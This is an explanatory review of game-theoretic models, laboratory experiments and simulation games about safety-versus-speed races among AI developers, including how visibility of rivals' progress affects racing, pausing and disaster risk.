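In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by a hair is certain to win. This is a strong assumption about research, where a weaker group sometimes has the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model but let luck play a part. They write about two states developing a dangerous military technology, with advanced AI as one example. If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety level, the probability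 that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the competitor with the higher k becomes certain to win, and the model turns into the earlier one.

Suppose two equally capable competitors start with the same precautions, and one of them gives up 10 percentage points of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6 and to 88% if m is 20. Cutting safety is tempting only when it greatly improves the chance of winning, so a more decisive race (one with a higher m) is usually more dangerous.

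Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects on this race. Competitors who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, because neither gains much from them, while those who learn that they are close may cut their precautions to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model also contains both effects, but decisiveness changes the balance between them.

As decisiveness falls, the weaker competitor wins more often, which adds to the risk because weaker competitors tend to be less careful. But cutting safety also improves a competitor's chances by less, so everyone has a reason to be more careful. When capabilities are public, the second effect is stronger, because close competitors no longer gain much from a tiny advantage and distant ones know the contest is lopsided. When capabilities are private, a weak competitor can't tell whether it has already lost, so it keeps taking risks for longer.

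In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the race is safer with public capabilities than with hidden ones when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and riskier when m is above 6. The earlier finding that openness is dangerous therefore holds only in decisive races, and Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the most decisive race possible.

The figure of 6 applies only to that example, which lies almost exactly on the boundary in the earlier model. That model's formulas give a risk of about 49% at these values whether capabilities are private or public, so the extra danger from openness that appears above 6 must shrink back towards zero as m becomes very large. With a higher μ, the extra danger would persist.

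Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. They think the wartime atomic bomb projects became more decisive as physicists grew surer that a bomb would work. By their reasoning, a race to train larger models by a known method is more decisive than a race to discover a new one.

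Competitors' beliefs about how decisive the race is may matter as much as how decisive it actually is. The model assumes that everyone knows this decisiveness, m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if they didn't, a competitor might cut safety merely because it thought its rival believed the race was decisive. A chief executive who declares that the company's next AI system will decide the race could then make a rival less careful without revealing anything about the system.

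Their model also relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption fits AI poorly, since a developer in third place can still release a harmful model. If the loser's precautions also matter, each competitor bears less of the consequences of its own choices and takes fewer precautions. In a fully decisive race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 0 if only the winner's precautions matter but 50% if both sides' precautions matter equally.

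### More resources and more firms

Firms can learn from a rival's giant chip order, but the order also gives the rival more resources to put into both speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between the two. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

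If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the risk is so high that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm would lose 20, and is otherwise worth 10 to the firm that builds it. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 8 by building it, so it wouldn't. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm expects to lose 12 if it stays out and 10 if it joins with an even chance of winning. In an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda gives the same reasoning, that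 a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on precautions. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, a wave of compute purchases could therefore both speed up development and reduce the danger, an outcome that can't occur in a model where teams can only trade safety for speed.

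Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a credible commitment to go slower, because its competitors respond by slowing down too rather than pressing ahead. But the competitors have to believe the commitment, and a non-binding announcement would give them little reason to.

### Exact knowledge and noisy moves

In all these comparisons between hidden and public capabilities, competitors unrealistically learn either each other's exact capabilities, without effort or expense, or nothing. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could have made the information "uncertain and fuzzy". Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the states in their model can't decide to disclose their capabilities or to spy.

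After Alder's chip order, Birch's position is between the model's private and public cases. Birch has raised its estimate that Alder has a breakthrough from 30% to 39%, but Alder doesn't know that Birch's estimate is 39%. In the public case, each side knows the gap and knows that the other knows it. When knowledge is partial, mistakes can push the risk above or below both the private and public figures.

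Suppose enmity is 1 and Alder is 0.6 ahead. If Alder knew this, it would choose a safety level of 0.6. If an impressive launch by Birch convinces Alder that its lead is only 0.1, and Alder follows the same rule, it cuts its safety level to 0.1. The risk rises from 40% to 90%, even though Alder is still 0.6 ahead.

Underestimating a rival can be just as bad. Suppose the lead is 0.1, but Alder thinks it is 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Birch knows the true gap and assumes that Alder does too, so it takes no precautions, as it would in the public case at this level of enmity. Birch wins, and because it took no precautions, a disaster is certain.

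The competitors also cannot respond to a move, because each chooses only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each cutting safety slightly whenever the others do. But that would require the teams to observe each other's precautions, which are often harder to see than a launch. Fudenberg and Koh describe such models as static games with "once-and-for-all decisions". In their own model, by contrast, firms keep adjusting as they learn, after a delay, how far a rival has got.

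Even if the models were otherwise right, it would be hard to say which of their cases describes AI developers. An enmity of 1 seems too high for most commercial competitors, since a company that loses its market to a safe rival is much better off than one caught in a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, however, that enmity can be high without any hostility if the winner's advantage is large enough, and some developers expect advanced AI to bring an enormous advantage. Lower enmity makes public knowledge look safer, but higher decisiveness, which seems plausible while developers are mostly scaling up similar methods, can make it look more dangerous. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the AI industry, so we can't tell from the models whether these companies would be more careful if they knew more about each other.

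### Giving up safety is not the same as saving time

The models also don't measure acceleration. Teams' scores determine who finishes first, but not when. If two teams cut their precautions by the same amount, their chances of winning don't change, and the model doesn't show whether the AI arrives a week or a year earlier. A 42% risk of disaster therefore can't be used to estimate how much sooner the AI arrives.

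A developer can also speed up without giving up any safety by raising more money, buying more chips and hiring more people. It may do so because of what it has learned about a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues exclude this possibility by fixing each state's budget, on the grounds that races for new military technologies are usually too short for budgets to grow much. This assumption fits AI companies poorly, because their computing capacity can triple in a year.

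Economists who study total effort in contests get a different result about disclosure. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2025) models competitors who decide whether to enter a contest and then how much to invest in winning. When the competitors are individuals, revealing how many have entered and how much each values winning always reduces expected total investment. When they are groups, revealing this information only within each group raises the total, while revealing it to everyone can raise or lower it. Investment here is closer to a developer's overall effort than Armstrong and colleagues' safety level is. Disclosure could therefore reduce total effort in a race while leading the closest competitors to take more risks.

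*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of development directly. Three AI companies choose what share of their compute to devote to making models more capable, while safety effort is fixed in the main version of the model. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months when the companies compete and would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

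Gan bases the assumed 18 months on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the competition so that the companies choose that speed. Gan calculates the 69 months from the model, but the result depends on other assumed numbers, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

In Gan's model, effort, time and safety are only loosely connected. If a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capability research from 50% to 25%, the period lengthens only from 18 months to about 22, because its stock of compute doubles every six months. Making every company spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%, because safety researchers would have much longer to learn before the most dangerous systems arrived. But the three companies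 in this calculation are identical, so none has a hidden lead for the others to discover.

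## Race models in which progress is seen late

In models of races that unfold over time, unlike in one-shot models, each competitor can respond to what it sees and anticipate the other's response. A developer may hold back because it expects its rival to find out and retaliate, so it matters a great deal how soon the rival would find out.

### Giving up, drawing level and fear of pre-emption

Economists first built these models to study patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to finish takes the prize. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two competitors take costly steps towards a finishing line, and each can see where the other is. Suppose two firms are alike except that Alder is two steps from the finish and Birch is three. Alder can always get there first, so Birch gives up because continuing would waste its money. Harris and Vickers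 found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival.

Birch, the follower, might stay in the race if Alder couldn't immediately see what it was doing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny lead can drive a follower out unless the follower has some chance of leapfrogging the leader. A delay before the leader sees what the follower is doing creates that chance, because the follower can increase its research and pull ahead before the leader reacts.

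Luck also keeps followers in the race. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) made progress partly random. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) likewise found that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. By this logic, Birch should work hardest when it learns that Alder is level with it and ease off when it learns that Alder is far ahead. In the laboratory, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort and followers the least, but *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of the 1987 model, found only limited support for it.

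Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that keep their progress secret. Each firm's invention improves at random moments, and either firm can end the race by patenting what it has. Patenting first is an advantage, but waiting may produce a better invention. An AI developer faces a similar choice between launching its current model and continuing to improve it.

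At the start, Alder assumes that Birch has little worth launching, so Alder waits until its own model is strong. As months pass without a launch, Birch has had more time to make progress and might need only one more improvement before it launches. Alder therefore becomes more afraid that Birch will launch first, and more willing to launch a weaker model.

If the firms could see each other's progress, the race would end sooner on average. Alder would see that Birch was close to launching and try to launch just before it. Birch would foresee this and launch earlier still, and this reasoning would continue until both were willing to launch quite weak models. Secrecy delays the launch because neither firm knows when the other is close. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, also find that rivals tend to lose less profit by rushing to move first when information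 is private. But research proceeds at a fixed rate in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, so openness brings the launch forward only because firms accept a less mature product, not because they develop it faster.

### Two firms that share a disaster

A firm that loses a patent race loses only its investment and the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm then has a reason to want the other to slow down, and perhaps a reason to slow down too.

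Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change that speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than racing. Developing at speed g is called pacing. Disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it does so at a hazard rate λ. In the simplest version λ is constant, and a hazard of 0.75 means about a 53% chance of disaster in one unit of time.

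Until there is a disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current profit per unit of time. If both race forever, their profits grow twice as fast but a disaster may end them, so the multiple is 1/(2 + λ). Both firms do better racing together than pacing together if the hazard λ is below 0.5. Pacing can't last in that case, because a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does.

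When the hazard is above 1, joint racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leading firm at the threshold does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never slows down. Slowing from 1 to 0.5 reduces its profit growth by 2 × 0.5 = 1 but avoids a hazard greater than 1.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and Alder is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of Birch. If Alder races, its future is worth 0.345. If it paces until Birch catches up, its future is worth 0.370 if Birch then paces too, but only 0.340 if Birch keeps racing. Alder therefore slows down only if it expects Birch to do the same after catching up.

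Faster safety research favours pacing because firms give up less speed by staying safe. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, one boundary would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4. But in this model, systems above the threshold remain dangerous even if development stops, so firms that pause still face risk until safety catches up. If safety starts too far behind, the leader keeps racing, even in the equilibrium where it would have paced from a safer start.

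### Why a longer lag rewards cheating

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys a new capability only after a fixed time L, the deployment lag. Until then, the capability earns nothing, endangers nobody and is hidden from the rival.

To sustain pacing, each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing too, and otherwise races forever. Suppose Alder secretly starts racing. Birch notices only after a time L, when Alder deploys the first model it developed while racing. Birch then starts racing, but its own faster models take another L to reach the market. During that second period, Alder sells models developed while racing, while Birch still sells models developed while pacing. Afterwards both race at full speed, so Birch never closes the gap of 0.5 × L that Alder opened.

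With the same values as before, Alder's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 until Birch's faster models appear, and at 2 − 1 = 1 afterwards. After allowing for discounting and the hazard, the value of cheating, counted from Alder's first faster deployment, is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)) / (1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) / (2 + λ)

The first term is Alder's profit before Birch's response reaches the market, and the second is its profit afterwards. Pacing survives if B(L) is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing. With a hazard of 0.75, the longest possible lag therefore satisfies

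0.4444 − 0.0808 × e^(−2.25L) = 0.4

so e^(−2.25L) = 0.55, and L = 0.598/2.25, or about 0.27 units of time. With a hazard of 0.9, the same steps give e^(−2.4L) = 0.232 and a limit of about 0.61.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 | Pacing never survives |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
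| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.4 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.75, if Birch could respond instantly, cheating would start a joint race worth 0.364. With a lag of 0.5, cheating is worth 0.418, more than pacing is worth. A longer lag gives Alder a longer period as the only fast firm and a bigger permanent lead. A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain because a disaster would end the cheating firm's profits too. At a hazard of 1, even cheating that Birch never noticed would be worth only 0.4.

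One unit of time in the model is the time a racing firm would need to multiply its profit by about 7.4 if its rival stood still. A lag of 0.27 units is long enough for such a firm to increase its profit by about 70%. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate how long that would take a real AI company.

Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so prompt information makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, in an earlier model of information technology projects from Yao and Weyant's *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty*, firms can tacitly agree to delay their research if each would retaliate against a breach, but a long information lag leads them to pre-empt each other instead.

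The assumption that hidden capabilities have no effect until deployment is questionable for AI. A developer can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, so its lead might grow by more than the race model allows before any rival noticed. An internal system could also cause a disaster before rivals knew it existed, in which case the threat of later retaliation would come too late.

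### When stopping is permanent

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Racing to Ruin* when firms with such preferences would stop. In their model, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing. After both stop, they keep earning from what they have built.

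If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go. Eventually the danger of continuing outweighs the gain, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. Alder can then stop safely, because Birch will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. In every equilibrium, both firms stop by that point.

But if news of a stop takes time to arrive, stopping first is risky. The firm's technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival hears the news and stops too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. A firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit per unit of time if both firms stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops and its rival never finds out.

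If news takes 20 units of time to arrive on average, stopping first is worth only 1.07. Each firm would then rather race forever if it expects the other to do the same, and disaster is certain. If news takes 2 units on average, stopping first is worth 3.24, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The threshold is an average delay of 15 units, which is surprisingly long given that disaster usually strikes after one unit. It is this long because the delay is random, so news sometimes arrives early, and a joint stop is so much better than a race that even a small chance of achieving it makes stopping first worthwhile.

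Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would prefer the other to stop first. If news that a rival has stopped takes an average of 2 units of time to arrive, a firm whose rival has already stopped gets a payoff of 5.45 by continuing until it hears the news, while a firm that stops first against a rival still racing gets 3.24. The result is a war of attrition, in which both firms keep advancing a dangerous technology while each waits for the other to stop. Faster news reduces the reward for waiting. If the average delay falls to 0.02 units, the payoffs become 9.90 and 9.76, and the firms have little reason to wait.

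If the danger persisted after both firms stopped, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher constant level of danger would prolong the race. Fudenberg and Koh explain that firms already facing a severe risk have less of a future to protect, so they lose less by adding to that risk.

### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

Alder may also worry that Birch would never stop, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy" and assume that neither firm knows whether its rival is crazy or rational.

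In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, nobody stops in any equilibrium if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, even if both are. If this chance is between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop together at once or race forever. Above 17%, two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability that they do has an upper limit, which falls as the chance rises. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as crazy, the limit is about 4%. Even a chance of about 9% can be enough for rational firms to stop because a joint stop is worth so much in the example.

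When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make disaster harder to avoid. Firms can stop either by choosing the same date or by one going first and the other following. Faster news makes it safer to go first, but it also makes it more tempting to ignore the common date and continue until the rival has visibly stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can stop on a common date. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting to see the rival stop is too tempting and going first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below about 0.56 units.

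A small improvement in transparency could therefore destroy an arrangement that a larger improvement would have replaced with a better one. If each firm thought there was less than about a 5% chance that its rival was rational, even instant news wouldn't help.

### When laggards rush

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, the states can make a riskier version of the same technology to get ahead. Each state's knowledge grows at random, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

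A simplified calculation shows when a laggard would rather rush than wait. Suppose it counts a disaster as a harm of 1 and losing to its rival as a harm of e, its enmity. It expects to lose if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Its expected harm is e if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6e if it rushes, so it rushes if its enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5%, its enmity would have to be above about 0.67. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and still has a reasonable chance of winning.

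In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, close competitors with known capabilities were the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the risk can instead fall when the laggard catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. A capable laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

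Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, the states' choice depends on the risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version they can build before reaching the safe level of knowledge. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys it, and if it is below about 17%, both always do. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research always favours restraint, because it raises a threshold that the firms can then follow without any risk.

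### When earlier sight restrains and when it provokes

Suppose a new source of information lets Birch see Alder's progress three months sooner. In a patent race, this can't support restraint, because each firm would gain by going faster even if the other promised not to. Birch will compete harder if it learns that the two are close, and may give up if it learns that Alder is far ahead. Seeing progress earlier helps enforce restraint only if both firms would rather pace together than race together. With the values used above, they prefer pacing only if the hazard is at least 0.5. If executives think the danger is smaller than that, or don't expect it to reduce their own profits, showing them a rival's progress won't sustain pacing.

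Birch must also detect a breach while retaliation can still reduce Alder's gains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and the race has no end, so Birch can still reduce those gains by racing once it detects the breach. If a short lead could decide the race permanently, as some developers expect of the first AI that can take over AI research, Alder might win before Birch could respond, and the tolerable lag would be much shorter than the formula gives.

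The worked example also starts with two firms that are already pacing. Companies that are racing have no agreement to enforce, so the immediate effect of seeing each other's progress sooner is to show them how close they are. Seeing it sooner could therefore speed them up now and still be necessary for any later agreement to slow down.

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers models how a firm might infer a rival's hidden progress from its purchases or hiring. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Birch eventually sees Alder's exact capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped arrives late but is always accurate. A chip order is an earlier signal than a launch, but a developer that was pacing faithfully might still order chips to serve customers or do safety research.

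If Birch treated every large chip order as a breach, then under the rule that sustains pacing, one misreading would start a permanent race. If it ignored chip orders and waited for a launch, it would detect a breach only after the full deployment lag. Tracking purchases and hiring could shorten that lag only to the extent that a developer secretly racing would buy or hire differently from one that was pacing.

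## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Two experiments from 2026 model an AI race, but they can't show whether seeing a rival made players faster, because every player could see the rival. Several older experiments on contests hid the rival from some players, but participants solved puzzles or paid for random draws rather than running fictional technology companies.

### An AI race with a visible rival

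In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers as representatives of rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned a player more points right away. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

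The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was highest, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen unsafe in every round. It was half that for a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds, and losers faced no risk.

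These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. If both players choose safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one chooses unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, or about 99 when it is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered a prediction before collecting their data: players would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The data didn't support it. From the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. Players facing a maximum risk of 10% chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The data also didn't support a second registered prediction, that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

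The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that is an increase from 50% to about 65%.

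Falling behind had a smaller and less consistent association with unsafe choices. After both players had chosen safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. But among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data, which makes chance findings more likely. Someone who tests ten patterns that don't exist has a 40% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% test of significance. The response to a rival's unsafe choice (p = 0.002) remains significant after a correction for ten tests. The effect of falling behind (p = 0.048) does not, and it isn't significant even without the correction if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. In another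 analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the estimated response to a rival's unsafe choice falls by more than half and narrowly misses significance.

A rival's last choice also depends on what happened earlier in the race, including what the player did to provoke it. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore treat the patterns as associations, not proof of cause, although the word "drives" in their title implies causation.

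Every player could see the rival's choices, earnings, risk and progress after each round. Even if players copy what they see, hiding the rival's choices might not make the race safer, because it would hide safe choices that may reassure players as well as unsafe ones that may provoke them.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People chose unsafe 56% of the time, but they varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell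 into two.

The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of people's next choice, with 48% of the total predictive weight. Its weight was similar for Claude Sonnet 5 (51%) but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices had barely differed between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

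A model can make plausible moves without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They report this test only for that model, so it's unclear how well the other seven understood the game. The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Changing one description in it, from a very cautious executive to a very risk-seeking one, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than a rival's move seems to have changed people's choices.

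### What facilitators saw in simulation games

In a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three lead facilitators observed over 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

In the games, companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams frequently spied on each other, and the theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Even when teams agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. The facilitators came to believe that people with only public information about AI development probably have a limited or mistaken picture of it.

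These are facilitators' observations, and nobody ran the same game with every team's progress visible for comparison, so the games can't show whether secrecy made the teams race. The designers also built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the races aren't surprising. The spying is more informative because it suggests that competitors who can't see a rival's progress may put effort into finding out. Players in the laboratory experiments couldn't do this.

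### Contests that hide the rival from some players

Participants could also see their rival's progress in the laboratory patent races mentioned earlier, Kassab and Xie's experiment and Zizzo's (2002) test of the Harris and Vickers model. In Zizzo's experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Both experiments show how people behave in different positions in a race, but not how they would have behaved without knowing where they stood.

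Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, had 96 students compete in ten-round contests. In each round, a player could pay $1 for a random draw that represented the quality of an innovation, and the player with the best draw at the end of the contest won $10. The students played eight contests in which they saw only their own scores and another eight in which they also saw the best score so far.

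Pairs of players bought an average of 8.50 draws when they couldn't see the leading score and 7.54 when they could, a fall of 11%. In a repeat of the experiment with groups of four and a $30 prize, showing the leading score reduced the average by 21%, from 18.83 draws to 14.93. Players who know they are ahead can save their money, and those who see a very high score may give up. Players who were behind still tried harder than those who were ahead. In the last round of the two-player contests, when the best score was 15 or lower, 63% of players who were behind bought a draw, compared with 20% of those who were ahead.

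However, in the theory behind the experiment, a leaderboard increases effort if the contest is long enough. A follower in a contest with a fixed deadline soon runs out of time to catch up, but AI developers have no such deadline.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied longer contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. According to Hudja and colleagues' summary, leaderboards increased both the number of entries and the quality of the winner. Building predictive models is much closer to AI development than buying random draws is. But the Kaggle contests all had leaderboards, so Lemus and Marshall had to simulate what would have happened without them. Competitions they ran among students gave some support to the same conclusion.

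Seeing a rival succeed can also show that a problem is solvable. *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, tested whether this encourages people to continue. In the experiment, 360 students raced in pairs to solve two puzzles for a $5 prize. In some contests, the first puzzle had a 20% or 40% chance of being impossible. Players could quit at any time and try an easier puzzle for $1. One group learned immediately when a rival solved the first puzzle, a second learned at a time announced in advance, and a third learned nothing unless the rival won.

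When everyone knew that the first puzzle was solvable, players were 17 percentage points more likely to quit it with immediate news than with no news, and almost all the quitters were behind. When there was a 40% chance that it was impossible, players quit equally often with immediate news and with no news. Those with no news tended to quit because they lost hope that the puzzle had a solution, while those with immediate news tended to quit after learning that they were behind. When at least one player reached the second puzzle, immediate news made it 28 percentage points less likely that both did. Mostagir and colleagues suggest that players took a rival's success as a sign both that the puzzle was solvable and that the rival was more skilled.

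News at a set time worked better. With the same 40% chance, it made players 18 percentage points less likely to quit than no news, and made it 15 points more likely that at least one would solve the first puzzle. Players seem to have kept working while they waited for the announcement. However, a large AI developer has less reason to quit than a student who can collect $1 elsewhere.

A rival's failures can be discouraging too. In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) had 56 people decide whether to pay for up to two attempts at an innovation that might be impossible. Keeping the results of the first attempt private encouraged more innovation than publishing them, whether the first successful player took the whole prize or all successful players shared it. Theory had predicted the opposite for the winner-takes-all contests.

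### The missing experiment

None of these experiments lets players see a rival's spending but not its progress, as AI developers do when a rival signs a chip contract. Ludwig and Lünser (2012), in *Observing your competitor*, came closest, with a two-stage contest in which some players saw their rival's first-stage effort. Players who had made more effort than their rival tended to ease off in the second stage, and those who had made less tended to increase theirs. The larger the gap, the lower the second-stage effort. According to Hudja and colleagues, the information changed how players divided their effort between the stages but not their total effort. If AI developers behaved the same way, a big chip order would speed up rivals who had been spending less and slow down those who had been spending more.

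But players in that contest saw their rival's effort only once. A closer test would have many rounds and no fixed end. The experimenter would secretly give some players a breakthrough that made their spending more productive, then divide the pairs into three groups. The first group would see nothing of their rivals, the second would see their rivals' spending, and the third would see their rivals' progress. Comparing the first two groups would show how much, if at all, seeing a rival's spending speeds development. The experimenter could also pay players for accurate guesses about their rival's progress, to learn whether they had drawn the wrong conclusion or drawn the right one but not acted on it.

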